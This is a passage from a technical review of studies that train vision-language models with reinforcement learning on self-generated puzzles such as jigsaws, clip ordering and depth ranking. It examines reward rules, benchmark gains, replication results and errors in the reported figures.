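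The cancellation also fails if some answers in the group have the wrong format. Suppose three well-formatted answers place 0, 1 and 3 tiles correctly, and a fourth omits the tags. The rewards are 0.200, 0.222, 0.267 and 0. The fourth answer gets an advantage of −1.68, and the other three get positive advantages, including the one with no tiles in place. Without the discount, the answer with no tiles in place would have had an advantage of −0.32. The discount therefore makes early training focus on format, and differences in solution quality count for more once the model reliably uses the tags.

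All of this depends on dividing by the standard deviation. Jeddi and colleagues subtract the mean but don't divide. They give full credit for each correct tile, with no discount for imperfect answers. If they added a discount factor of 0.2, every advantage in a group without a perfect answer would be a fifth as large.

### Other scoring rules

Wang et al. and Xie et al. score ordering tasks more simply. Their accuracy reward is the fraction of positions that are correct, with no discount. Wang et al. add 0.5 for the correct format, and Xie et al. add 0.2. For questions with a single answer, such as the angle of a rotation, Xie et al. give 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

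Wang and colleagues require the answer to be a list of whole numbers in a grid, but their stated rules don't require each number to appear exactly once. Xie and colleagues don't describe such a requirement either. Applied to the 3×3 jigsaw above, the three sets of rules would give these total rewards for well-formatted answers:

| Answer | Wu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
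|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| Two tiles swapped | 0.36 | 1.28 | 0.98 |
| Random order, on average | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| "1" in every position | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.31 |

Under the simpler rules, answering "1" in every position scores as well as an average guess. The models may not have used this shortcut. The one Xie and colleagues trained on jigsaws solved almost a third of 3×3 puzzles exactly, which it couldn't have done by repeating one number. Still, a validity check takes only a line or two of code, so there is little reason to leave it out.

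The much larger format reward used by Wang and colleagues makes less difference than it appears to in the table, because its size matters only while some responses still break the format rules. If every answer in a group has the correct format, the extra 0.3 raises all the scores equally and GRPO removes it. A format reward can also be the only thing a model learns from. On a 3×3 jigsaw with an all-or-nothing accuracy reward, almost all the differences in reward within a group would come from the tags, so the average reward could rise to the value of the format reward and stay there without the model learning to place any tiles.

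Yang and colleagues need a more elaborate rule because their task has two parts. Their scorer calculates the share of tiles the model put in the correct group and the share it put in the correct position within that group, then multiplies a weighted sum of the two by a discount. An exact answer gets 1, an invalid one gets 0, and correct formatting adds 0.1.

Mixing two 2×2 pictures gives eight tiles and 40,320 possible answers, two of which are right because the groups can come in either order. Partial credit is therefore as important here as in a 3×3 jigsaw. The scorer keeps the better of the two ways to match groups to pictures, so any valid answer gets at least half of the credit for grouping. For example, if a model puts only a quarter of the tiles in the correct groups, swapping the groups makes three quarters correct. This does little harm under GRPO, which rewards an answer only for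 scoring better than the other answers sampled for the same prompt.

### What the questions cost

Once the corruption function is written, generating more questions takes almost no work. Xie and colleagues made their 591,000 questions by applying five tasks to each photograph. They could have made more by sampling new angles, shuffles and crops from the same photographs.

Tasks that use two pictures allow far more combinations. A collection of 118,000 photographs contains nearly 7 billion different pairs. Yang and colleagues make this argument for their own method but caution that the count doesn't guarantee more efficient learning, since a training run uses only a small fraction of the pairs.

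Some tasks need more than ordinary photographs. Wu and colleagues made 300,000 depth-ordering questions from ScanNet, a collection of indoor scenes recorded with depth cameras, so nobody had to label the distances by hand.

The main remaining requirement is computing time, because the model has to answer every question several times. In the runs with written reasoning, Wang and colleagues used 64 questions per step, eight answers per question and 1,000 steps, or 512,000 responses per run. Yang and colleagues ask for the final lists without any reasoning, so each response is much shorter.

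## Puzzles made from still images

Vision-language models can learn to solve image puzzles they could barely attempt before. Four main studies have tested whether this also helps them answer ordinary questions about pictures. All four trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL with about 3 billion or 7 billion parameters (3B and 7B), but they used different puzzles and measured the results differently.

| Study | Proxy tasks | Training images | Tests |
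|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, May 2025 | Two-piece jigsaws | COCO | Four benchmarks |
| Wu and colleagues, September 2025 | Nine-piece jigsaws | 118,000 from COCO | 13 benchmarks |
| Guo and colleagues, October 2025 | Rotation, four-piece jigsaws, patch position, contrastive | About 4,000 from MMBench, more in some runs | Six question-answering benchmarks, ImageNet, captions |
| Xie and colleagues, April 2026 | Rotation, nine-piece jigsaws, gap filling, point matching, view matching | 118,000 from COCO | The same 13 as Wu and colleagues |

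COCO is a public collection of everyday photographs, and MMBench is a multiple-choice test of image understanding. Guo and colleagues presented the study at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. All the models had already finished their ordinary training, so "untrained" means only that a model had not yet practised on puzzles.

### Learning the puzzles

Wang and colleagues used the smallest possible jigsaw, a photograph cut into two pieces, and asked how the pieces were placed relative to each other. The untrained 3B model was right 48.5% of the time on 1,000 test photographs, where guessing would give 50%. After training it was right 96.8% of the time. They then gave it larger puzzles that it had never practised, again asking about only two pieces at a time:

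| Puzzle | Chance level | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pieces | 50.0% | 48.5% | 96.8% |
| Three pieces in a line | 50.0% | 47.5% | 58.8% |
| Four pieces in a line | 50.0% | 48.8% | 52.2% |
| 2×2 grid | 12.5% | 12.2% | 13.1% |

With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.6 points for a score near 50% and about 1 point for a score near 12.5%, so the last two results are hard to distinguish from guessing. Even the three-piece result is low. Two of the three pairs in a line of three are neighbours, so a model that kept its full accuracy on neighbours and guessed on the remaining pair would score about 81%.

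Wang and colleagues conclude that untrained models do no better than guessing on two-piece puzzles, but the result depends on how the question is worded. They also asked models for the original position of every piece, which for two pieces is the same two-way choice. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, answering directly, scored 91.7% when asked for original positions and 52.5% when asked for the relative position. GPT-4.1, reasoning first, scored 79.0% and 54.1%. A low puzzle score can therefore reflect difficulty with the question rather than with seeing the picture.

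Larger puzzles have been hard even for much stronger models. In a small informal trial, Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 could solve 2×2 jigsaws but struggled with 3×3. *JigShape* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five frontier models on puzzles of 16 to 256 pieces. Its pieces have interlocking tabs, so two patches of plain sky can't be swapped, and a conventional solver confirmed that each puzzle had exactly one solution.

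GPT-5.5 placed about 70% of the pieces correctly in 4×4 puzzles, where chance is 6.25%. The other four models tested, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok-4.2, did no better than chance. In 8×8 puzzles, where chance is about 1.6%, GPT-5.5 placed 4% correctly. Li and colleagues published these results in July 2026, and newer models may do better.

They also used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer and slightly larger relative of the 7B model, on the puzzles. It placed 97% of the pieces correctly in 4×4 puzzles with tabbed pieces, but only 10% when the same pictures had straight-edged pieces. It had mostly learned to fit tabs into slots and made little use of the pictures on the pieces.

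A model can be good at answering questions about pictures without being good at jigsaws. GPT-4.1 averaged about 74.5% on the four target benchmarks that Wang and colleagues used, but only 20.7% on two-piece questions about 2×2 puzzles. Progress on the puzzles is therefore weak evidence of progress on the target task.

### Reasoning first or answering directly

The four target benchmarks cover spatial relations and depth (CV-Bench), basic visual patterns such as orientation (MMVP), computer-generated indoor scenes (SAT), and counting computer-generated vehicles (Super-CLEVR). Wang and colleagues trained and tested each model in two ways. In one, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. In the other, it gave only the answer. These are the average scores before and after training on two-piece puzzles:

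| Model | Reasoning first | Answering directly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.60 → 72.03 | 79.98 → 80.10 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 57.64 → 60.86 | 69.59 → 73.18 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 53.91 → 59.96 | 66.21 → 67.65 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 43.44 → 56.66 | 61.09 → 71.03 |

Jigsaw training raised the 7B model's average by 6.4 points when it wrote out its reasoning (left-hand column), but telling the untrained model to skip the reasoning raised its score by 14.4 points. When the model answered directly, training improved its two-piece puzzle score from 50.4% to 98.9% but its target average by only 0.12 points. Writing out its reasoning had probably been hurting the model, and the 6.4-point gain probably came from reducing that harm rather than from learning much about pictures. Wang and colleagues themselves warn that the improvements in the reasoning models might be superficial.

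The smaller models improved when answering directly, but much of the gain came from one benchmark. InternVL2.5-2B, which is from another developer, rose from 51.0% to 83.5% on Super-CLEVR, which has only 200 questions. That increase contributed 8.1 points of the model's 9.9-point average gain across four benchmarks. Its gain on the other three averaged 2.4 points.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with another puzzle, in which they trained the 3B model to draw a box around a displaced piece of a picture. This training raised the model's score on locating items on a computer screen from 57.38 to 72.48 when it reasoned first, but only from 79.08 to 81.05 when it answered directly.

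In one run, Wang and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2-VL-2B that had not been taught to follow instructions. Its reward rose quickly because it learned to put its answers in the required format, but its accuracy on two-piece puzzles then stalled at 50%, the chance level.

Direct answers aren't always better. Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 63.00 on the target benchmarks when it reasoned first and 56.19 when it didn't. A fair test therefore has to give the untrained model whichever instruction suits it best. Otherwise, puzzle training can get credit for a gain that a different prompt would have produced for free. (Comparing the two columns after training is less clean, since the direct-answer models trained for 2,000 steps and the reasoning models for 1,000.)

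### Gains that remain with direct answers

Wu and colleagues report more encouraging results for larger models. They had the 7B model reason while training on 3×3 jigsaws, but tested both it and the untrained model with direct answers, so bad reasoning can't have lowered the untrained model's scores. The average over 13 benchmarks rose from 58.91 to 62.07, with gains of 1.1 to 6.1 points on every benchmark.

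Two-piece puzzles had barely helped the same model when it answered directly, and several things could explain the difference. The 3×3 puzzles are far harder. Wu and colleagues also sampled about 4.1 million answers during training, compared with about 1 million in Wang and colleagues' direct-answer runs. The two studies also used different benchmarks, except for MMVP, where the score rose by 6.0 points with the 3×3 puzzles and fell by 0.3 with the two-piece puzzles.

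Xie and colleagues reran the nine-piece training with the original code and got an average of 61.79, close to the published 62.07. This is the closest any of the image studies comes to an independent replication, and it supports a gain of about three points. Gains on individual benchmarks varied much more between the two runs. On the fine-grained part of MMStar, a general picture-understanding test, the original run gained 6.06 points and the rerun only 1.11. On MME-RealWorld, which uses detailed real-world images, the original run gained 2.55 points and the rerun 4.17. A gain of a few points on a single benchmark can therefore largely disappear when someone repeats the training.

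Xie and colleagues then trained on all five of their tasks together. The 13-benchmark average rose from 54.87 to 58.31 for the 3B model and from 58.91 to 62.75 for the 7B model, and neither model got worse on any benchmark. The 3B model gained 11.34 points on MMVP and 9.81 on DA-2K, a depth benchmark, and these two gains made up nearly half of its total improvement. It gained only 1.37 points on MMBench.

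The rerun of the nine-piece method gave averages of 56.72 for the 3B model and 61.79 for the 7B model, so the five-task mixture led by 1.6 and 1.0 points. But training on the mixture ran for 2,000 steps, and the nine-piece recipe calls for 1,000, so extra training may explain some of the lead. When Xie and colleagues trained the 3B model on one task at a time for 1,000 steps, the average gains ranged from 1.46 to 2.13 points.

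A rough comparison using those single-task runs suggests that the discount on partial credit matters little for the target benchmarks. With 3×3 puzzles and the 3B model, Xie and colleagues got 56.79 without the discount and 56.72 when they reran the nine-piece method, which applies it.

The five-task 7B model also beat three 7B models trained by reinforcement learning with supplied answers or judgements. Those models averaged between 58.50 and 60.17. This doesn't show that proxy tasks can replace expert labels, because the other models were mostly trained on different skills. ThinkLite-VL, for example, focuses on multimodal reasoning, while the 13 benchmarks mainly test perception.

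Xie and colleagues also added puzzle training to such a model, ThinkLite-VL, and raised its average score on 13 benchmarks from 59.70 to 62.35. Its score on MathVision, a set of math problems with pictures, rose from 30.92 to 36.25, and its scores on four other reasoning benchmarks rose by between 0.2 and 2.6 points. Wu and colleagues found a similar MathVision gain from jigsaws alone, but the score on MMMU, a test of college-level subjects, fell from 55.11 to 54.22. Training on perception thus left reasoning mostly intact, but the only large reasoning gain was on MathVision.

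### Reinforcement learning or imitation

Because every puzzle comes with its answer, a developer could use supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Two of the studies compared the methods on the same puzzles.

For training on nine-piece jigsaws, Wu and colleagues report that the average benchmark score rose from 58.91 to 60.13 with supervised fine-tuning and to 62.07 with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning thus produced a little under 40% of the gain from reinforcement learning. It improved scores on 11 of the 13 benchmarks and slightly beat reinforcement learning on two, VSR (spatial relations) and DA-2K. Its worst result was on LISA-Grounding, where the model has to find the object a description refers to. That score fell from 71.89 to 66.59, while reinforcement learning raised it to 74.54. This benchmark alone accounts for nearly a third of reinforcement learning's overall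 lead over fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues found a clearer difference with two-piece puzzles and the 3B model:

| Training | Reasoning first | Answering directly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.64 | 69.59 |
| Fine-tuning | 57.81 | 69.48 |
| Reinforcement learning | 60.86 | 73.18 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 58.91 | 69.92 |

Fine-tuning alone barely improved results on the target benchmarks, and it seems to have limited the gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. DeepSeek and other developers often fine-tune first to teach a model the answer format, but these models learned it quickly without fine-tuning.

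Wu and colleagues suggest that imitation makes a model overfit to the jigsaw, while reinforcement learning encourages skills that carry over to other tasks. The drop on LISA-Grounding is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it directly. Reinforcement learning did better on average in both studies, but each reports only one result per method, and the rerun of the nine-piece training shows how much scores on a single benchmark can vary between runs.

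### The largest reported gains

Guo and colleagues report much bigger improvements. They trained the 3B model separately on each of their four proxy tasks. In the contrastive task, the model sees two altered pictures and must decide whether they came from the same original. In the position task, it must identify which quarter of a picture a patch came from.

| Proxy task | MMBench | SEED-Bench | ImageNet, 200 options |
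|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.99 | 60.83 | 57.10 |
| Rotation | 80.38 | 69.10 | 58.48 |
| Jigsaw | 77.82 | 67.67 | 60.80 |
| Position | 80.08 | 69.77 | 67.14 |
| Contrastive | 69.27 | 61.90 | 61.78 |

Like SEED-Bench, the ImageNet test was multiple-choice, and the model chose the name of the object in a photograph from 200 options. Training on position helped most, followed by the contrastive task, which had lowered the MMBench score by 3.7 points. When the model had to name the object without options, the best gain was smaller and came from rotation, which raised the score from 24.93% to 29.19%.

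On four further benchmarks, position training gave the best average, 53.12. The reported starting average is 45.85, but the four starting scores actually average 46.59, so the gain is about 6.5 points instead of the reported 7.3.

#### Captions

Guo and colleagues also tested captioning, which has no single correct answer. They had GPT-4o compare each model's captions with those of three other models, then rescaled the results to a range of 0 to 100. They report that contrastive training produced the largest gain, raising the average score from 48.31 to 56.45.

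The reported averages don't match the scores beside them. The untrained model's three scores are 0.00, 6.48 and 92.96, which average 33.15. The trained models' scores average between 50.47 and 54.98, and rotation ranks first instead of the contrastive task. All four proxy tasks helped by either set of averages, but the gain could be about 8 points using the reported averages or about 22 using the recalculated ones.

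One example caption also shows why a judge's preference is an imprecise measure of accuracy. The untrained model described a scoreboard reading "1 0 0" behind a tennis court as a sign. The rotation-trained model correctly identified it as a scoreboard but added that one player had won all three sets, which those digits don't show.

#### Training on the benchmark's own answers

To compare the proxy tasks with real labels, Guo and colleagues trained another copy of the 3B model on the correct answers to 60% of each benchmark and tested all the models on the remaining 40%. On MMBench, the untrained model scored 72.63, the rotation-trained model 81.35, and the answer-trained model 84.93. On SEED-Bench, the untrained model scored 62.00, the model trained on position (the best proxy task) 69.80, and the answer-trained model 73.21. On both benchmarks, the proxy task achieved about 70% of the gain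 from real answers.

That is an impressive share for training that used no labels, but the proxy models may have had an advantage. Their basic training set was about 4,000 samples from MMBench. Guo and colleagues don't describe removing the test pictures from this set, so a model may have practised on the same pictures it was later tested on. It never saw the answers to the test questions, and a developer who already has unlabelled pictures from the target task could reasonably do the same. But the result would then measure adaptation to known pictures, and the gain on new ones could be smaller.

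Adding images from other datasets raised the position-trained model's MMBench score from 80.08 to 81.38 with SEED-Bench, and to 82.42 with both SEED-Bench and ImageNet. MMBench images were in every training mixture, so these runs don't show how well the model would do without those images.

Position training produced much smaller gains in a separate test on artificially damaged pictures when the damage was slight. After the mildest change in brightness, the untrained model scored 68.47 and the trained model 68.54. After the mildest change in saturation, the trained model scored slightly lower, at 66.54 against 66.70. The trained model did better with severe damage, scoring 34.01 against 28.64 under the strongest change in contrast. Training seems to have made the model more robust on this test, but without the general improvement of at least seven points that the MMBench and SEED-Bench results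 suggest.

#### The 39-point gain in relation reasoning

The most striking figure is for relation reasoning, one of six groups of questions in MMBench. Guo and colleagues report that rotation training raised it from 41.54 to 80.54, a gain of 39 points. The group has three categories:

| Category | Untrained | Rotation-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Nature relation | 64.25 | 70.39 |
| Physical relation | 47.87 | 64.89 |
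| Social relation | 38.37 | 88.37 |
| Average of the three | 50.16 | 74.55 |
| Group score as printed | 41.54 | 80.54 |

The printed scores appear to contain a calculation error. They match an average that counts social relation twice and leaves out nature relation. For the untrained model, for example,

(47.87 + 38.37 + 38.37) ÷ 3 = 41.54

The same formula reproduces the printed scores for the other three proxy tasks to two decimal places. If each category is counted once, the gain is 24.4 points.

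Most of that still comes from the 50-point jump in the social-relation category, which covers questions about how the people in a picture are related. It is hard to see why identifying rotated photographs would teach a model so much about this. The other proxy tasks also raised the social-relation score to between 81 and 86. Even the contrastive task did so, although it made the model worse overall and cut its nature-relation score from 64.25 to 36.87.

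I infer that the untrained 3B model was losing marks for some reason other than a lack of visual skill, perhaps because of how it gave its answers, and that training on any of the four tasks fixed this. All four required the model to finish with a clearly marked answer. Guo and colleagues don't test this explanation, but one could do so by training a model with a reward for format alone and seeing whether its social-relation score rises as much.

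Scores in the other 19 MMBench categories also all rose after rotation training, by an average of 6.3 points, so this category accounts for only part of the improvement. Some of those gains could also come from better-formed answers, but the scores alone can't show how much.

The 7B model gained far less, going from 86.37 to at best 87.73 with jigsaws. Its detailed results contain another error, because the rows for the contrastive and position tasks are identical in all 20 categories. The category scores reproduce the contrastive model's group scores, such as 77.73 for logical reasoning, but not the position model's 79.06, so the position row appears to be the copy. The position model's overall score of 86.25 is also identical to the contrastive model's and may be wrong too.

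### Why the gains cannot be compared across papers

A reader might conclude that the four-task study found a much better method, since it added 7.39 points on MMBench and the five-task mixture added 1.37. But the studies report different scores for the same 3B model before any puzzle training:

| Benchmark | Guo and colleagues, untrained | Guo and colleagues, best proxy task | Xie and colleagues, untrained | Xie and colleagues, five tasks |
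|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 72.99 | 80.38 | 77.15 | 78.52 |
| V* | 59.16 | 68.06 | 76.44 | 80.63 |
| MME-RealWorld (lite) | 32.41 | 38.19 | 42.68 | 43.67 |

V* tests whether a model can find small details in large pictures. Guo and colleagues report a gain of 8.9 points on it, but their trained model still scores 8.4 points below the untrained model in the other study. On MME-RealWorld, their model also improves but still scores below the other study's untrained model. Puzzle training didn't fully make up for whatever lowered their starting scores.

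Details of the test can produce differences like these, including the prompt, the image resolution, and the program that extracts the model's answer. In tests by Wang and colleagues, instructing the untrained 3B model to reason before answering changed its average score by 12 points, more than any average gain from puzzle training on the 13 benchmarks. A low starting score also leaves more room for improvements that have little to do with vision, such as learning to give a clear answer.

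Scoring rules can differ as well. Wang and colleagues report an MMVP score of 78.00 for the untrained 7B model, while Wu and colleagues report 54.66, both with direct answers. MMVP has 300 questions in 150 pairs, and a common rule gives credit only when both answers in a pair are right. That probably explains the gap, since every MMVP score reported by Xie and colleagues, who used the same tests as Wu and colleagues, corresponds to a whole number of pairs out of 150. If so, the 11.34-point gain reported for their 3B model means it got 17 more pairs right.

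For each benchmark, Guo and colleagues report the largest improvement among four separately trained models, so the reported model can differ between benchmarks. Picking the best of several noisy results makes the gain look larger than a developer should expect from choosing one method in advance. Xie and colleagues instead report one five-task model on all 13 benchmarks.

The nine-piece and five-task studies are the exception. Their scores for the untrained 7B model match on all 13 benchmarks, which suggests that both studies tested it the same way, and the rerun compares the two methods directly. Their gains of roughly three to four points are therefore the most dependable estimate for image puzzles so far.

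### Newer designs

Later work has tried to make jigsaws more demanding. Yang and colleagues published two-photograph puzzles in November 2026. Training starts with random pairs, which are often easy to separate (a model can tell a beach from a kitchen by colour, for example), and then moves on to harder pairs.

To find these pairs, Yang and colleagues use two existing image networks. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, so it is good at judging whether two pictures have similar subjects. DINO learned from pictures alone and is more sensitive to visual structure. Each possible pair gets the score

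similarity according to CLIP − λ × similarity according to DINO

where λ sets how much the second term counts. A high score means that the pictures have similar subjects but differ in their details, so the model has to look closely to sort the tiles. Some versions also increase the number of tiles from four to six per picture.

Yang and colleagues report that the method improved the 7B model in all five categories of image benchmark they used and did better than earlier self-supervised training. Their model learns to answer without written reasoning, so it has no reasoning habit to correct during training. Because it must still put its answers between tags, a format-only comparison would be useful here too.

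*Agentic Jigsaw Interaction Learning for Enhancing Visual Perception and Reasoning* (2025) lets the model solve a jigsaw over several turns rather than give the full order of the pieces at once. The untrained 7B model solved only 9.5% of 2×2 puzzles. Training raised its score by 4.2 points on V* and by 5.2 on HR-Bench-8K, another test with very large images. The nine-piece jigsaws had added 3.7 and 3.8 points on these benchmarks, and the five-task mixture had added 4.7 and 4.4. Solving puzzles interactively may help the model learn them, but it hasn't yet produced clearly larger gains on the target tasks.

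## Ordering tasks for video and depth

A jigsaw made from a photograph tests only where pieces belong in a flat picture. A video also records the time of each frame, and a depth camera records the distance to each point. A program can sort by these times or distances and save the order as the known answer. Researchers used time in this way long before RLVR. *ViSS-R1* (2025) lists older tasks in which networks sorted shuffled frames or decided whether a video was playing forward or backward.

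### Putting video clips in order

Wu and colleagues' video task uses 100,000 videos, each at least 24 seconds long. A program cuts each video into six equal clips, trims the ends of the clips so that the model can't order them by matching adjoining frames, and shuffles them. The model sees up to 12 frames from each clip and must list the clips in chronological order. It can earn partial credit, as in the image task.

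After 1,000 training steps, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved most on AoTBench, the test closest to the puzzle, which measures whether a model can tell the direction of time. Its score rose by 5.2 to 6.2 points, depending on whether it was given 16, 32 or 64 frames. Scores on the other 12 benchmarks rose by 0.4 to 3.4 points, about 1.7 on average. Training with four clips instead of six produced smaller gains.

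On AoTBench, showing the untrained model more frames from each video helped about as much as training did. Going from 16 to 64 frames raised its score from 45.5 to 52.4, while training raised the 16-frame score to 51.7. The two improvements largely add up, since the trained model scored 57.6 with 64 frames.

*MVP* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines ordering with filling in missing frames. Two to four frames are removed from a 15-frame sequence and mixed with other frames from the same video. The model has to pick out the missing frames and put them in order, with partial credit for a correct frame in the wrong position. Training on 50,000 of these questions raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score on six benchmarks by 4.0 points, using 64 frames. In the same tests, a 7B jigsaw model, apparently the one from Wu and colleagues, scored 3.4 points above the original model.

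These averages look better than the earlier ones partly because the untrained model started lower. It scored 32.9 on LVBench, a test with very long videos, compared with 40.4 in the tests by Wu and colleagues, and reached only 38.2 after the new training. A newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, gained less, at 1.7 points on average.

### Three tasks from one video

He, Qu and colleagues, in *VideoSSR*, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, trained a model on three tasks at once:

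- **Anomaly grounding.** The program alters one stretch of a video, for example by turning it upside down, and the model gives the start and end times of that stretch.
- **Object counting.** The program draws circles, rectangles and triangles on a few frames, and the model counts each shape.
- **Temporal jigsaw.** The program shuffles equal segments of the video, and the model restores their order.

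The scorer gives partial credit on all three. For anomaly grounding, the reward is the overlap between the altered stretch and the model's answer, divided by the total time the two cover. If the altered stretch runs from 10 to 20 seconds and the model answers 12 to 24, the overlap is 8 seconds and the total is 14, so the reward is 0.57. For counting, a model that finds three of four circles gets 0.75 for circles.

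The jigsaw reward depends on how far each segment is from its correct place:

reward = 1 − (sum of distances ÷ largest possible sum)

With six segments, the largest possible sum is 18, for a fully reversed order. Suppose a model puts the first segment last and keeps the other five in order. The first segment is five places off and the others are each one place off, so the reward is 1 − 10/18 ≈ 0.44. The rule used by Wu and colleagues would give this answer no credit for accuracy because no segment is in its correct position, even though five of the six are in the right relative order.

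To check that the tasks were hard enough, He and colleagues built VIUBench, a test of 2,700 such questions. GPT-5 scored 58.7 and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 19.5, barely above the 16.1 expected from guessing. Results on the test also show that the gains from puzzle training can be narrow. The video jigsaw model from Wu and colleagues solved 20.3% of six-segment puzzles, up from 0.7% before training, but its anomaly-grounding score fell from 8.1 to 2.1.

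He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 30,000 questions, which raised its VIUBench score to 51.9. They report an average gain of 5.1 points over 17 benchmarks with 48 frames. That average includes VIUBench, which is made of the training tasks and rose by 32.4 points. Without it, the average gain is 3.4 points and the median is 1.5.

The biggest gains on outside benchmarks were again close to the proxies. QVHighlights, where a model finds the moment that matches a description, rose by 14.7 points. Vinoground, which tests whether a model can tell apart captions that describe events in different orders, rose by 10.6. VCRBench, where a model puts the steps of an activity in order, rose by 7.9. Training on one task at a time makes the pattern clearer:

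| Training | Video-MME (general questions) | CharadesSTA (finding a moment) | VCRBench (ordering clips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 50.3 | 7.4 |
| Anomaly grounding | 64.8 | 53.8 | 4.1 |
| Object counting | 64.9 | 51.4 | 5.5 |
| Temporal jigsaw | 64.8 | 51.0 | 15.9 |
| All three | 65.2 | 52.1 | 10.7 |

Each task raised the score on general questions by less than a point. The jigsaw more than doubled the score for ordering clips, while the other two tasks lowered it. Mixing all three gave the best general score but lost part of the jigsaw's gain in ordering clips.

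The choice of alteration also mattered. He and colleagues tried 14 kinds for anomaly grounding and kept the four with the highest Video-MME scores, so Video-MME isn't a fully independent test of the final model. Four of the 14 involved time, such as speeding up a stretch of video, and each of these left the score slightly below the untrained model's. The researchers suggest that Qwen3-VL relies on written timestamps to follow time, so visual changes in speed may confuse it.

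*EvoVid* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gets a time interval without altering the video. One copy of a model sees a short window of the video and writes a question about it. Another copy sees the full video and has to answer the question and locate the window. The window's times are on record, but the reference answer to the question is only the model's own most common answer. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained about 2 points on average over six benchmarks.

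### Whether the models use frame order

Many video benchmark questions can be answered from the frames in any order, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model has learned to follow the order of events. A simple check is to shuffle the frames at test time. If the improvement depends on frame order, most of it should disappear.

In *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?*, Sadhu and Cooper (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-4B on ordered and shuffled frames before and after reinforcement learning on ordering clips, identifying the direction of time, and choosing the next frame. On 105 questions about simulated collisions, its accuracy rose from 16.2% to 50.5% with frames in order and from 20.0% to 49.5% with frames shuffled, so most of the gain did not depend on frame order. Before this training, the model scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so part of the improvement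 may come from learning to answer in the expected form.

Across all models, training methods and tests, 38 of 41 confidence intervals for the advantage of ordered frames included zero. The typical interval was about 10 points wide, too wide to rule out an advantage of a few points. Shuffling also leaves some clues about time, because a frame of a broken cup must have been filmed after a frame of the same cup intact, whatever order they are shown in.

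Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ORDO*, compared different order tasks directly, using supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. They trained two models on 4,000 examples of each kind and averaged the results over four motion benchmarks:

| Training examples | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards or backwards | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Three shuffled segments | +3.0 | +2.9 |
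| Computer-made clips whose answers depend on order | +7.9 | +4.8 |

The models learned almost nothing from the forwards-or-backwards task and never did better than chance on it during training. In the computer-made clips, many of the answers come in pairs, where reversing a clip turns one answer into the other. For example, a clip of a ball speeding up shows a ball slowing down when played in reverse. The frames are the same, so a model can only tell the two clips apart by the order of the frames. When Luan and colleagues shuffled the frames during training, the average score changed by less than a point.

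They also made similar questions from unlabelled real footage by changing its speed and direction. The gains were 2.9 and 1.9 points, no better than with jigsaws of shuffled segments. So the advantage over jigsaws appeared only with computer-made clips, which allow more control over motion than raw recordings.

### Ranking points by distance

In the depth task from Wu and colleagues, numbered red circles mark six points on a picture of an indoor scene, and the model lists the points from nearest to farthest. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B for 800 steps on questions from a set of 300,000 they had made from ScanNet.

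They also tried two tasks that used several views of one room. In the first, the model matches each view to a description of how the camera moved, such as "move forward 2 metres and turn left". In the second, it matches each view to a camera position marked on an overhead picture of the room.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Depth ordering | Matching movements | Matching positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
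| DA-2K | 54.45 | 71.56 | 60.15 | 58.99 |
| SAT-Real | 48.66 | 64.00 | 64.67 | 62.00 |
| OmniSpatial | 42.66 | 45.99 | 44.55 | 44.22 |
| VSI-Bench | 37.74 | 40.64 | 38.97 | 38.78 |
| SPARBench | 35.75 | 38.31 | 36.53 | 34.31 |
| ViewSpatial | 36.52 | 38.62 | 37.94 | 36.69 |
| All-Angles | 47.56 | 49.06 | 48.22 | 48.22 |
| 3DSRBench | 57.42 | 58.13 | 55.89 | 57.17 |

Training on depth ordering helped most on DA-2K, raising the score by 17.11 points. This is expected, since the DA-2K task, picking the closer of two marked points, is almost the same as the training task. The two matching tasks raised the DA-2K score by 4.5 to 5.7 points and the ordinary image jigsaw raised it by 5.9, so about two-thirds of the gain from depth ordering seems specific to training on depth comparison.

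The score on SAT-Real, which tests spatial reasoning on real photographs, rose by 15.34 points. But all three tasks raised it by 13 to 16 points, so depth practice can't be the main reason. The test also seems to have only 150 questions, because every SAT-Real score in the table matches a whole number of correct answers out of 150. The gain would then be 23 more correct answers.

Scores on the other six benchmarks rose by an average of 2.2 points with depth ordering. The smallest gain was 0.71 points on 3DSRBench, although that benchmark tests three-dimensional understanding of ordinary photographs. Both matching tasks lowered the 3DSRBench score. Wu and colleagues suspect that current models understand three-dimensional space too poorly to benefit from the harder multi-view tasks.

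### What a depth sensor contributes

These distances required no human labeling, but someone had to record them by carrying a depth camera through each room, so a developer can't apply the method to an arbitrary collection of pictures from the web. Video ordering can use any video, because the frames are already in sequence.

Depth sensors can also be wrong, especially on glass or shiny surfaces, and the scorer would then consistently reward the wrong order. Requiring a minimum depth gap between points protects against small errors but not large ones.

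Liu and colleagues took depth data from two collections. The makers of one, MegaDepth, calculated distances by comparing many photographs of the same place, without a depth sensor. Liu and colleagues describe their answers as 100% accurate, which is true of the program's record of a shuffled or flipped tile. But a depth answer is only as accurate as the measurement or reconstruction it comes from.

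### Combining flat pictures and depth

Liu and colleagues built 81,053 questions covering five tasks. Three need only a photograph: restoring shuffled tiles, finding a flipped tile and filling a gap. In the fourth, the model ranks three regions by depth.

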